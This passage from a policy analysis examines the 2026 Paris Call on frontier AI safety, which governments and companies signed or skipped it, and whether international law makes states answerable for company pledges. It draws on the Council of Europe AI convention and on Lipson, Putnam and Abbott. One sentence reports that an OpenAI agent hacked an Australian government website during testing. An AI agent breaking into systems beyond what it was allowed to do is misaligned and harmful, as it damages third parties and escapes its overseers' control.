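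The Call includes each of these in a weaker form. Companies will support independent evaluation where they find it appropriate, and publish whatever is not sensitive. The signatories see value in sharing alerts. The section on responsibility covers "all actors", while Macron mentioned only those who develop models. His summary left out the governments' promises on whistleblowers and liability, though he could have presented the whistleblower promise as France's own contribution.

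Open Magazine reported that participants had "agreed" on the three priorities. That reading is understandable given Macron's wording, but there is no public evidence that the US Treasury Secretary agreed to anything.

Britain's account was quite different. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 10 Downing Street, 2026) described a call about AI and did not mention a declaration. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The British government controls both of these. At Seoul, British ministers had instead put the companies' promises first.

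This may not have been a deliberate change of approach. Downing Street published its account about two hours before the Élysée posted the Call, and Britain was not yet on the list of signatories. Britain's signature is still notable because it refused to sign the Paris declaration of February 2025. The Call deals much more directly with the security questions that Britain had found missing from the earlier declaration.

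### Who stayed out

The United States took part without signing, as it had in February 2025. Neither Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nor the White House seems to have given a reason, but American policy is a likely explanation. The head of the US delegation in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI outright, and the Call refers to common standards and national authorities' oversight of companies, several of them American.

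Six weeks earlier, AI executives had signed a separate accord at the White House, which Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) described as a "moral" agreement to police themselves. The signing came a week after OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing. The American government was therefore willing to promote voluntary safety promises, at least when it hosted the signing.

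China did not sign either. It may not have been invited, since the Élysée listed no Chinese representative among the participants. It had signed the much broader Paris declaration in 2025. The new text might have put China off because it recognises the role of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the new name for the network of AI safety institutes. China was not among that network's founding members.

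Google and Meta are the most important missing companies, as Stanciuc noted. Neither appears to have publicly explained its absence. Google's is more surprising because the head of Google DeepMind had been at Evian. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are also missing from both lists. A common framework for evaluating frontier models would be much less useful without these companies, since customers and governments would want to compare these companies' models with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

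Some hosts of earlier summits, including India and South Korea, did not sign. Neither did the EU, which had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. France's declaration of February 2025 was vague and drew 58 countries, while the Call is more detailed and drew nine governments. Accepting fewer signatories for more detail is reasonable if the nine carry out the Call, but it weakens any claim that the Call represents an international consensus.

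### CeSIA's criticism and the case for signing

CeSIA, a French AI safety nonprofit, criticized the Call as too weak, Stanciuc reported. The text supports this criticism. It contains no deadline for the common framework, the repository, the shutdown mechanisms or the whistleblower channels. It also contains no common limit on risk, such as a capability that no developer may release, and no request that companies set their own limits.

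The lack of deadlines matters because deadlines make pledges easier to check. Many companies missed the Seoul deadline, but having one let outsiders count who had published a safety framework. Mistral, which missed that deadline, has now signed a new pledge without one.

The organisers' main argument is the need for cooperation. The signatories argue in the Call that frontier models cross borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Macron likewise argued that safety depends on cooperation between the people who build AI and the people who govern it. If that is right, companies and governments need to agree on how to test models and report accidents before they can agree on limits, and a joint declaration is a sensible place to start.

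They also make an economic argument that independent evaluation would "foster the necessary trust" and lead more people to adopt AI. The prospect of wider adoption gives companies a commercial reason to take part, but it also gives companies and governments a reason to want reassuring results.

Some specialists in AI risk signed the Call. Bengio signed for LawZero, his safety research organisation, and Henry Papadatos for SaferAI. AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, also signed. Their signatures suggest that they found the Call worth supporting, but not necessarily that they thought it was enough.

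CeSIA's objection and the organisers' case are partly compatible. Cooperation on testing would be valuable even without limits, because regulators need comparable results before they can set sensible limits. But it is hard to see why the text had to leave out dates. Governments could, for instance, have promised to open their whistleblower channels by the end of 2027 without waiting for any scientific agreement. The organisers do not seem to have explained the omission. The most likely reason for it is that a text with deadlines would have attracted fewer signatures.

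### The first weeks after the Call

By early December 2026, no signatory appeared to have announced the common framework, the public repository or a new whistleblower channel under the Call. Less than a month had passed, so this is weak evidence of failure. The French government also does not seem to have named anyone to coordinate the work. This is more worrying, because nobody is responsible under the Call for building the repository.

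Britain has taken the clearest next step. On 30 November, Burnham said people must remain able to direct advanced AI and made this central to Britain's G20 presidency, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These closely match the Call's provisions on shutdown mechanisms, alerts and outside evaluation, although the compact is a separate proposal.

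Agreeing on such a text would be harder at the G20, but also more important. The G20's members include the United States, China, India, South Korea, Germany, Italy and the EU, none of which signed in Paris. If Burnham could persuade the United States and China to accept even the Call's cautious language on incident reporting, he would achieve something Macron did not.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek common international safeguards before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. EconoTimes mentioned plans for both legislation and cybersecurity reviews, so some narrower measures may come sooner.

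This order of work makes the promise Britain had just signed harder to keep. The Call relies on national authorities to establish or recognise the safety standards that companies must meet, but the British government wants to agree on standards abroad before it writes a dedicated law. Until it does either, a British official trying to hold Synthesia or OpenAI to the Call would have few standards to cite beyond existing law and the companies' own policies.

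## What a government owes when it announces a company's promise

A foreign government would find it even harder to hold Britain to what OpenAI or Synthesia promised in Paris. Under international law, states are responsible for their own conduct and promises. When a minister announces a company's promise, the state has usually promised nothing itself, and the company's failure to keep it is usually not an act of the state.

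### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains the standard rules. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that sets out and develops international law. Its articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them, but international courts regularly apply them. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it, meaning the law treats the conduct as the state's own, and breaches one of its international obligations.

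What ministries, courts and other state organs do is always attributable to the state. What a private company does is normally not, but there are exceptions, and three of them matter here:

- **Delegated authority (article 5).** The law of the state empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, and the company is acting in that role. A firm that guards prisoners under a government contract is a typical example.
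- **Direction or control (article 8).** The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when it does the thing in question. State ownership is not enough by itself.
- **Adoption (article 11).** The state "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own, even if it had nothing to do with it at the time.

Article 11 seems closest to what happens at summits, where governments take credit for what companies have done, but it requires more than that. In its commentary on the article, part of its *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001), the International Law Commission discusses the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the militants' initial attack was not Iran's act, although Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act when Ayatollah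 Khomeini and other Iranian authorities endorsed it and decided to prolong it. The Commission distinguishes this from ordinary approval, since governments often praise private conduct without accepting responsibility for it.

### When a public statement binds a government

A government can also bind itself just by speaking. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that these statements legally bound France. Australia had given nothing in return and had not accepted the statements, but the court required neither. The statements were binding because France had intended to be bound, which the court inferred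 from its words and the circumstances.

The judges also said that courts should interpret such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action. In 1995, for example, France announced new underground tests, and New Zealand tried to reopen its 1974 case. The Court refused because that case had been about tests in the atmosphere.

The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) condenses this case law into ten rules. A declaration can bind a state if it is public and shows a will to be bound. The speaker must have authority to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have this authority, and other officials may have it within their own field. The terms must be clear and specific, and the declaration cannot impose obligations on other states. A state that is bound by its declaration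 cannot revoke it arbitrarily.

Remarks to the press often fail these tests. Mali's president told a journalist that his government would accept a mediation commission's ruling on its border with Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through Mali's capital. In 1986 the Court found that this statement did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made a formal agreement if they had wanted to be bound, and they had not. Every government that has announced company pledges at an AI summit could also have made a formal agreement, and did not.

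### A Seoul signatory that publishes nothing

Mistral, a French company, promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and had not done so by that December. Britain and South Korea had announced the promise. Did either government break a promise of its own when Mistral missed the deadline?

Mistral's failure to publish was not the conduct of either government. Neither country's law gave Mistral governmental authority, and neither government told it not to publish. Neither government adopted the failure as its own, either. The British government said that it had "secured" the commitments, which is a claim to have persuaded the companies. Even if that amounted to adopting the promise, it did not amount to adopting Mistral's later silence.

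The announcement did not create an obligation for Britain either. It was public, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had the authority to bind his country, but he was describing what companies had agreed to do. He did not say that Britain would make them do it, or what Britain would do if they failed. To make a binding promise, he would have had to say something like "Britain will ensure that every signatory publishes a framework by February 2025". His lawyers would surely have objected, since Britain had little power over a company in Paris. Britain also could not have obliged France to act.

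If another government had believed the announcement and put off its own AI law as a result, that reliance would not help its legal case much. The guiding principles entitle states to rely on a declaration only if it meets the conditions for binding the speaker's state.

South Korea is in a slightly more awkward position with Samsung, which is based there and published a framework only for AI that runs on devices. The South Korean government could pass a law requiring more. But the power to regulate a company does not make the company's promise the state's, and the Seoul text does not commit home governments to enforcing it.

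A government can still be responsible for its own failure to act, as Iran was in the first phase of the embassy case. States also have a general duty not to knowingly let people use their territory to violate other states' rights. If a model built in South Korea caused serious damage abroad, the injured country might argue that the South Korean government should have prevented it. The Seoul announcement could be evidence that the government knew about the danger, though it would not be the source of the duty. This argument is largely untested for AI, and a missing document does not by itself harm another country.

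### A Chinese signatory that skips its tests

The Chinese case looks stronger because the state was more closely involved. CAICT, a state research institute, drafted the AIIA pledge and promoted it abroad. A signatory could still release a model without the red-teaming it promised.

CAICT's conduct may well count as China's, depending on CAICT's status in Chinese law and whether it was exercising public authority when it drafted the pledge. But CAICT broke no international obligation by drafting the pledge or praising it at a conference. The failure to test was the company's conduct, and China would be responsible for it only through some further link, such as an official telling the company to skip the test.

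Two signatories are state-owned, but under article 8 state ownership alone does not make their conduct attributable to China. If officials had ordered companies to sign, the signing itself might be attributable. A foreign government would still have to identify an international obligation breached by the failure to run the test, and a text whose own wording is "industry self-regulation" is unlikely to have created one.

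It would also be hard to argue that China had bound itself by a public statement. Other states cannot presume that the head of a research institute speaks for a country, and CAICT's promise to "contribute Chinese wisdom and Chinese strength" by carrying out the pledge was too vague to be binding. The answer would probably be different if Premier Li Qiang had told the 2025 Shanghai conference that China would ensure every signatory tested its models before release. China could have kept such a promise, since it already regulates the release of public chatbots, but no Chinese leader is known to have made it.

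The table applies the tests to five public statements.

| Statement | Could the speaker bind the state? | Is it about the state's own conduct? | Is it clear and specific? | Does it bind the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French leaders, 1974: no more atmospheric tests after that year's series | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the Court held |
| Rishi Sunak, 2024: leading companies have agreed to the same safety commitments | Yes | No | Yes, about the companies | No |
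| CAICT, 2025: it will contribute "Chinese wisdom" by carrying out the companies' pledge | Doubtful | Partly | No | No |
| Xi Jinping, 2026: 5,000 AI training places over five years | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Possibly, but he probably meant it politically |
| Governments in the Paris Call, 2026: confidential channels for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Partly, with no date | Probably not |

Xi's offer comes closest to the French statements, though it doesn't involve company pledges. It would still be hard to show that he intended a legal obligation, because leaders regularly promise aid in speeches without intending to let recipients sue for it. Legal intent would be similarly hard to show for the Paris Call, because the Dutch government labels it a "diplomatic statement".

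### What states accepted in the Council of Europe's treaty

Some governments have accepted a legal duty to deal with private AI developers, though it is not yet in force. In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention that was the first binding international treaty on AI. The text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

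Article 3 separates public authorities, and private actors working on their behalf, from other private actors. Governments must apply the convention in full to the first group, which would include a company that runs a benefits system for a ministry. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this corresponds to the Commission's rules on delegated authority and on direction or control. The convention therefore applies in full where a company's conduct would already count as the state's.

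Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from the activities of all other private actors, including most AI developers most of the time. It must submit a declaration explaining whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can amend the declaration at any time.

The "other measures" can include company pledges. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says that a party does not necessarily need new legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". It also mentions "industry agreements to facilitate self-regulation" as one way to carry out the convention. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but the drafters prepared it alongside the treaty, so it is good evidence of what they intended.

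This is the closest international law comes to a formal national contribution made up of company promises. If Britain ratified the convention and declared that it would address private-sector risks partly through voluntary commitments like those from Seoul, a company's broken promise would not automatically put Britain in breach. But Britain would still have to address the risks and report to the other parties within two years on what it had done. If its only measure was a set of pledges that it knew companies were ignoring, it would struggle to argue that this was "appropriate". The host of a summit does not face this difficulty when it announces company pledges.

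However, the convention would not make all of the Seoul promises binding. It generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what companies promised in Seoul concerns that stage. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. They must require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate" and consider whether to ban certain uses, but the convention sets no threshold at which a developer has to stop.

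### The dispute over companies

Stoyanova found that the early drafts published in June 2022 and February 2023 applied to AI "regardless of whether" public or private actors were responsible for it. The negotiators removed this wording in the July 2023 draft.

They then argued about whether the treaty should cover companies by default. The EU wanted it to cover them unless a government exempted them, while the United States wanted it to cover them only if a government chose to include them. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the United States, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* also lists Israel, and reports that these countries threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

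Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the talks, attributes the American position mostly to domestic law. Congress had not passed general rules for AI companies, and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies, so his negotiators could not promise much about anyone else. EU officials had an easier task because the AI Act was going to regulate companies in Europe whatever the treaty said. They eventually accepted weaker wording to get more countries to sign.

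The same American administration announced the White House commitments in July 2023, the month the direct rules for companies disappeared from the draft treaty. There is no evidence that one event caused the other, but the voluntary promises gave American diplomats something to offer on private developers while refusing binding rules for them.

The companies had little reason to lobby hard. Meta, Microsoft and IBM, which all signed the White House commitments, were among the private organisations in the treaty talks. Hoxtell reports that corporate attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, because American companies expected no new rules from the treaty and European ones would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

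Scholars disagree about what to call the final compromise. Hoxtell considers it a victory for the opt-in, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls the second option an opt-out. Neither label is quite right, because a government that declines to apply the convention's principles to companies must still address the risks those companies create. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice.

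In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, the legal affairs committee called the draft treaty's separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole". The Assembly had concluded in 2020 that voluntary self-regulation was inadequate because it does not necessarily lead to democratic oversight. The committee hoped reporting and peer pressure would persuade governments to go further over time. That is plausible, but nobody can test it until the treaty takes effect.

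### Signed by 21, ratified by one

By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect at least three months later, so it cannot have entered into force by early December 2026.

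Britain and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it, which gives them only a limited duty not to defeat its purpose. The United States signed in September 2024, under Biden, and the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, seems unlikely to ratify. South Korea, which announced the Seoul commitments with Britain, has not signed, nor have China, India and the United Arab Emirates.

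Three signatories have filed declarations under article 3. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have not filed declarations and can wait until they ratify. They would then have to explain whether they plan to meet a legal duty partly through company pledges.

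### Expectations without a legal duty

Unenforceable promises can still matter. Hoxtell writes that voluntary AI frameworks, such as those of the OECD and the UN, lack enforcement but carry "some normative weight" and can provide a foundation for later rules. On this view, a government that announces a company's pledge leads others to expect it to care whether the company keeps the pledge, and risks embarrassment if it does not.

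There is some evidence that non-binding texts influence law. The Council of Europe lists the Hiroshima code among the documents that negotiators of its AI convention took into account, and says the Bletchley Declaration was one of several political declarations that inspired the talks. Wording that seven American companies accepted in July 2023 thus reached the treaty's drafters through the G7. It is harder to show that this wording changed the treaty. The convention's clause on identifying AI-generated content resembles the companies' promise on watermarking, but it could also have come from the EU's AI Act, which covers the same subject and is on the same list.

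The evidence of political damage is weaker, and most of the known damage has been to companies. The British lawmakers who accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments did not target the ministers who had announced its promise. The British government did have to answer to a parliamentary committee over access to unreleased models, but the damage was modest and domestic. No foreign government appears to have complained publicly to Britain or South Korea about the frameworks that companies never published.

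## What governments gain, and what it costs them

Governments have a reason to keep announcing companies' promises if doing so creates no legal duty and has caused little trouble abroad. The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Who drafted the promise | Who signed it | How a government presented it | What governments promised themselves | What anyone checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments and Hiroshima code, 2023 | No named drafter for the pledge; G7 governments agreed the code | 7 companies, later 16; none signed the code at its launch | "A significant diplomatic achievement" for the US | Proposals for monitoring tools | Academics scored the 16; the OECD publishes unverified reports on the code |
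| Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–24 | Probably governments and companies, using METR's idea | 16 companies at Seoul, later 20 | Britain and South Korea "secured" it | Proposals for shared risk thresholds | METR counted 12 published frameworks by December 2025 |
| China in Paris, 2025 | CAICT | 17 companies | A CAICT official mentioned it at a side event | Nothing linked to the pledge | Nothing yet |
| China in Shanghai, 2025–26 | CAICT and other institutes | 22 companies, all to the 2024 version | "Chinese wisdom and Chinese strength" | Training places and a new organisation, in 2026 | 18 companies described their practices; nobody seems to have verified them |
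| New Delhi, 2026 | Unknown; companies probably helped | 13 companies | "A significant outcome" of India's summit | Nothing under the pledge | Nothing yet; statistics are due by the 2027 summit |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Unknown | 9 governments and 9 companies | Macron claimed commitments "from all" | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Nothing yet |

In most of these cases, governments' promises were vaguer than the companies' promises about AI safety or transparency, or concerned something else, such as China's training places. The Paris Call comes closest to an exception, because its whistleblower channels are as specific as anything the companies promised in it. No government promised to hold the companies to their word, and academics, nonprofits and the companies themselves did most of the checking.

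The United States took the content of its pledges to other governments, China kept its companies' pledge under Chinese institutions, and the summit hosts collected signatures mostly from companies based elsewhere. The American and Chinese governments could therefore regulate nearly all their signatories at home, while the hosts had full power over only a few of theirs.

Governments seldom explain why they promote company pledges, so one has to infer their motives from what they did. Of seven plausible gains, a visible result for the host has some of the best support, and a seat for an excluded country has the weakest.

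### Speed without a legislature

The Biden administration got its commitments within a few months, whereas a law would have had to pass a Congress in which each party controlled one chamber. Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, told Tech Brew (2023) that the White House might "feel stymied by the split Congress" and want to look active. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that most of the administration's work on AI had been nonbinding and that going further would require Congress.

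Pledges let Washington act quickly, though Congress was not the only route to binding action. Bender also pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator that opened an investigation into OpenAI in July 2023, the month of the announcement. Pledges are also faster than treaties such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, which was still not in force in early December 2026.

This gain explains the other cases less well. Rishi Sunak's party had a majority in the House of Commons, so he could probably have passed an AI law. China introduced interim rules for AI-generated content in 2023, more than a year before its companies signed their pledge. India had just issued binding rules on deepfakes when its minister announced voluntary commitments. These governments must have had other reasons for choosing a pledge.

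### A first draft of the international text

American officials gained the most. They came to the G7 with wording that seven companies had already accepted, and the Hiroshima code uses whole phrases from it. The Seoul text later repeated all eight commitments.

This success was not obvious at first. Three days after the White House announcement, Depp found it "conspicuous" that Washington had consulted 20 governments and few had followed its lead. His colleague Noah Greene thought that intergovernmental bodies were too slow to develop significant standards and that American diplomats might do better in bilateral talks. But the G7 published its code 14 weeks later. The G7 may have been quick because it has so few members. If so, its example is a poor guide to what the UN could do.

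Britain and South Korea also gained influence over a later text, because the Chinese companies' pledge borrows from the Seoul commitments. No international text appears to have borrowed from the Chinese pledge. India is not an example of such influence either, because diplomats had settled almost all of the New Delhi Declaration before the companies' commitments appeared. Timing may explain the difference. There was little agreed language on frontier AI in 2023, but by 2025 governments and companies had already accepted several texts that they could use instead of a new pledge.

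### A visible result for the host

A summit host needs something to announce by a fixed date, and a dozen companies can agree on specific promises more easily than 90 countries can. Britain, South Korea, France and India all benefited from this.

Some of the benefit can go to the next host. The Seoul deadline fell at the Paris summit of February 2025, so France received a series of company announcements that Britain and South Korea had arranged the year before. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford described leading companies publishing their latest safety documents during the summit.

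The American case does not fit the pattern of hosts using company pledges, because Japan, not the United States, chaired the G7 in 2023. China's 2026 conference does not fit it either. China announced training places and a new international organisation and barely used its companies' pledge, which suggests that hosts rely on companies when they have little of their own to offer. Britain is a partial exception, since it promoted its publicly funded AI Safety Institute alongside the pledges.

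### Credit for a national industry

South Korea and India provide some evidence that these pledges help governments promote domestic AI companies. Naver and Samsung appeared beside OpenAI and Google on the Seoul list, and four Indian developers appeared beside them on the New Delhi list. For a small company like Soket, being on the New Delhi list was valuable publicity, whatever the promises required. CAICT likewise praised Chinese industry when it reissued the Chinese companies' pledge.

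American companies were already better known. Tim Fist, another CNAS researcher, observed that the seven White House signatories included most of the organisations able to build frontier systems. The list therefore also demonstrated American dominance, whether or not this was intended.

No signatory to the Seoul announcement had its headquarters in Britain, so Britain's part in it needs another explanation. Credit for a national company can also become awkward for a government. France's Mistral, for example, missed the Seoul deadline.

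### A seat for a country left out of other forums

China had the most obvious reason to use a company pledge to gain a place in international discussions, because the network of AI safety institutes formed without it. But it responded by setting up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and its companies' pledge played little part. Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA let China join global discussions without imposing binding safety requirements that might make its developers less competitive. A company pledge would serve the same purpose, but there is no sign that the pledge won China an invitation anywhere.

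Technical work seems more useful for this purpose. Paul Triolo, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues' account of the 2026 Shanghai conference, thinks Chinese organisations have much more to offer foreign counterparts than they did in early 2025. His main example is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose OpenCompass system tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. Foreign researchers can use or criticise such tests, which they cannot do with a list of signatures.

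India, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, gained prominence in February 2026 by hosting the summit. The companies' commitments gave it something to announce as host. Zhipu's signature at Seoul probably helped the hosts more than it helped Beijing, because they could point to Chinese representation.

### Freedom to change course, and no duty to act

Every government in the six cases could still change its policy on the companies' promises, and some did. The Trump administration never had to withdraw from the White House commitments. India left severe risks out of its summit's pledge without renouncing the Seoul text. CAICT revised the Chinese pledge, apparently without collecting new signatures.

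Companies are also free to drop their pledges, which is a disadvantage for any government that wants those pledges to last. In February 2026, less than two years after signing in Seoul, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and Britain could not have stopped it.

The pledges also put almost no duties on the states. It is harder to show that governments wanted this. The best evidence is that the United States resisted binding rules for companies during the Council of Europe negotiations. The EU, however, endorsed the Hiroshima code, passed the AI Act and then ratified the Council of Europe's convention, so supporting a voluntary text does not always mean avoiding a binding one.

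### Lipson on informal agreements

Political scientists studied arrangements like these long before there were AI summits. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) argues that a treaty makes a promise more credible because the country stakes its reputation on it. But states often choose less formal agreements because they want to make a less conspicuous promise, skip ratification, reach a deal quickly and quietly, or stay free to change or abandon it.

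One of Lipson's examples is SALT II, an arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that never took effect. President Reagan criticised the treaty but said in 1982 that his government "would not undercut" it. He left it unclear which parts the United States would observe.

This theory accounts well for the speed and flexibility of the American approach in 2023, and for the wording of the Paris Call. It doesn't explain why governments publicized company pledges so heavily, with leaders on stage and lists of famous signatories. Despite this publicity, it often remained unclear who had made the promises.

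Lipson also limited his analysis to exchanges, in which each state gives something up and might profit from cheating. No foreign government gave Britain a concession in return for the Seoul commitments, so none had a concession to withdraw when Mistral published nothing.

### Putnam on two-level bargaining

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) compared a national leader to someone playing at two tables. At the international table (Level I), leaders negotiate a tentative agreement. At the domestic table (Level II), each leader needs enough support to ratify it. This ratification can be informal. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity plan their government agreed with the International Monetary Fund, the plan has failed at Level II even without a vote.

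A country's "win-set" is all the international agreements that would win enough support at home. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. A larger win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also lets other negotiators press the country for more concessions. A small win-set can be an advantage because a negotiator can truthfully say that further concessions would not pass at home.

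This helps to explain why Washington went to the companies first. They would have to carry out any code of conduct, so their signatures amounted to informal ratification in advance. American negotiators then knew that the wording they offered the G7 was acceptable to seven of the main companies affected. The same logic also explains the negotiators' success in the Council of Europe talks, where the narrow range of terms on private companies that could win approval at home strengthened their bargaining position.

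Putnam distinguishes cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader sincerely makes a promise but cannot deliver it at home. Britain's difficulty after Bletchley looks only partly similar. The government announced testing of unreleased models and then could not get access to all of them, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were not Sunak's constituents. Putnam's model does not cover a leader who depends on companies that are another leader's constituents. Nor does it account for the Paris Call, which American companies signed but the American government did not.

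Putnam's main example, the Bonn summit of 1978, differed from the AI summits in that governments made promises about their own policies. West Germany promised extra public spending, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. They kept nearly all these promises, and President Carter said afterwards that the leaders had been careful not to promise more than they could deliver. Putnam found that a powerful group inside each government had already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to win the argument. The Seoul deadline may have helped safety staff inside companies in the same way, though outsiders would find that hard to confirm.

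### Abbott and colleagues on orchestration

*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways of governing through someone else. In delegation, a government gives an agent authority and can take it away. In orchestration, the government recruits a willing intermediary and influences it with money, guidance or public approval. It cannot give the intermediary orders, so it has to find one that already shares its goals.

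They expect orchestration to be more common in democracies, among governments that lack direct power over the problem, and where many actors could veto a formal decision. The American case fits because of Congress, and the British case fits because most frontier developers were abroad. China fits as the opposite case, since authoritarian governments dislike giving up control and China had a state research institute draft its companies' pledge and recruit the signatories.

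Two other expectations from Abbott and colleagues fit these cases less well. The first is that a government seeking credit will prefer an agent it closely controls, while one avoiding blame will prefer an independent partner. But British and Indian ministers claimed credit for the promises of companies they did not control. The second is that governments will insist on hard control when a goal is very important to them. Sunak made AI safety one of his main international projects but still relied on voluntary promises, perhaps because he had no better option.

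The theory is most useful for predicting which promises will fail. Orchestration works badly when partners would have to risk large losses, and halting a valuable model would be such a loss. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, early modern governments relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes, and the notables were bad at taxing themselves. AI companies are in a similar position when they judge whether their own models are too dangerous to release.

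*Orchestration* (2015), a chapter by the same four scholars, places the intermediary between the organisation that wants something done and the actors whose behaviour has to change. But at the AI summits, companies were both the intermediaries and the actors whose behaviour had to change. Bodies such as the OECD and METR came closer to being true intermediaries, but neither could require a company to do anything.

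### Displacement or preparation

Critics worry that pledges replace state obligations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described AI governance initiatives as more "a patchwork of guiding principles" than binding regulation, and listed the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code among the voluntary ones. This description points to a lack of binding rules but doesn't show that pledges caused it. Bender's comment about wanting to look active suggests how they might, since a minister who can display signatures may face less pressure to legislate. Abbott and colleagues call the worst outcome "whitewashing", in which a government pretends to govern while achieving almost nothing.

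Other writers see pledges as preparation for law. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the White House commitments "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. Wildeford thought voluntary commitments were a better starting point than many assumed, but that stronger measures would soon be needed. Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, reported a similar view from speakers in Paris, who complained of patchy results and said legislation might be needed, while the Hiroshima process was standardising the questions.

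Another argument for the pledges is that governments could get nothing better. Abbott and colleagues write that, unless delegation is a realistic alternative, the right comparison is with no governance. By that standard, even a weak pledge can be worthwhile. The argument is persuasive for the United States in 2023, less so for Britain, and least so for China, which already regulated the release of chatbots.

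Counting laws will not settle the dispute, because governments that do not want to legislate are also more likely to seek pledges. Better evidence would come from inside the lawmaking process:

- Displacement would be more likely if officials or lobbyists had cited a pledge as a reason to delay or weaken a bill that otherwise had enough votes.
- Preparation would be more likely if drafters had taken clauses from a pledge, or if a government had legislated because companies broke one.
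- If no workable bill had enough support before the pledge, then the pledge was probably all that the government could get.

There are better documented examples of voluntary measures preparing for later regulation. China's regulations on algorithms and deepfakes drew on earlier industry recommendations, and California's law on safety frameworks resembles the promise companies made at the Seoul summit. But some companies had such frameworks before Seoul, so California's legislators could have taken the idea directly from them.

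Britain is the most plausible case of pledges displacing legislation. More than two years after announcing the Seoul commitments, it still had no dedicated AI law. But ministers may have been reluctant to regulate anyway, in which case the pledges reflected that reluctance and did not cause the lack of a law. Internal advice from those years would help show which explanation is right, if officials ever release it.

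### Dependence on companies that can refuse

A government that counts company pledges among its achievements needs signatures from the few companies that can build frontier models, so each refusal matters. France could not make up for the absence of Google and Meta from the Paris Call by recruiting Synthesia and Domyn. Abbott and colleagues describe the same problem in defence, where governments often keep contractors despite delays and cost overruns because they have few alternatives.

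Companies can also use this power before they sign. The Paris Call's loose conditions on outside evaluation may be a result, because a host that wants well-known companies at its ceremony has little reason to insist on stricter ones.

Helping a national company grow may not secure its loyalty. After the EU created its single market, governments helped domestic banks become large enough to resist foreign takeovers. By the early 2010s, many of those banks depended less on their home countries and lobbied for European rather than national supervision. A country that promotes its own AI developer at summits could similarly lose the developer's loyalty once most of its customers are abroad.

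### Credibility when a pledge lapses

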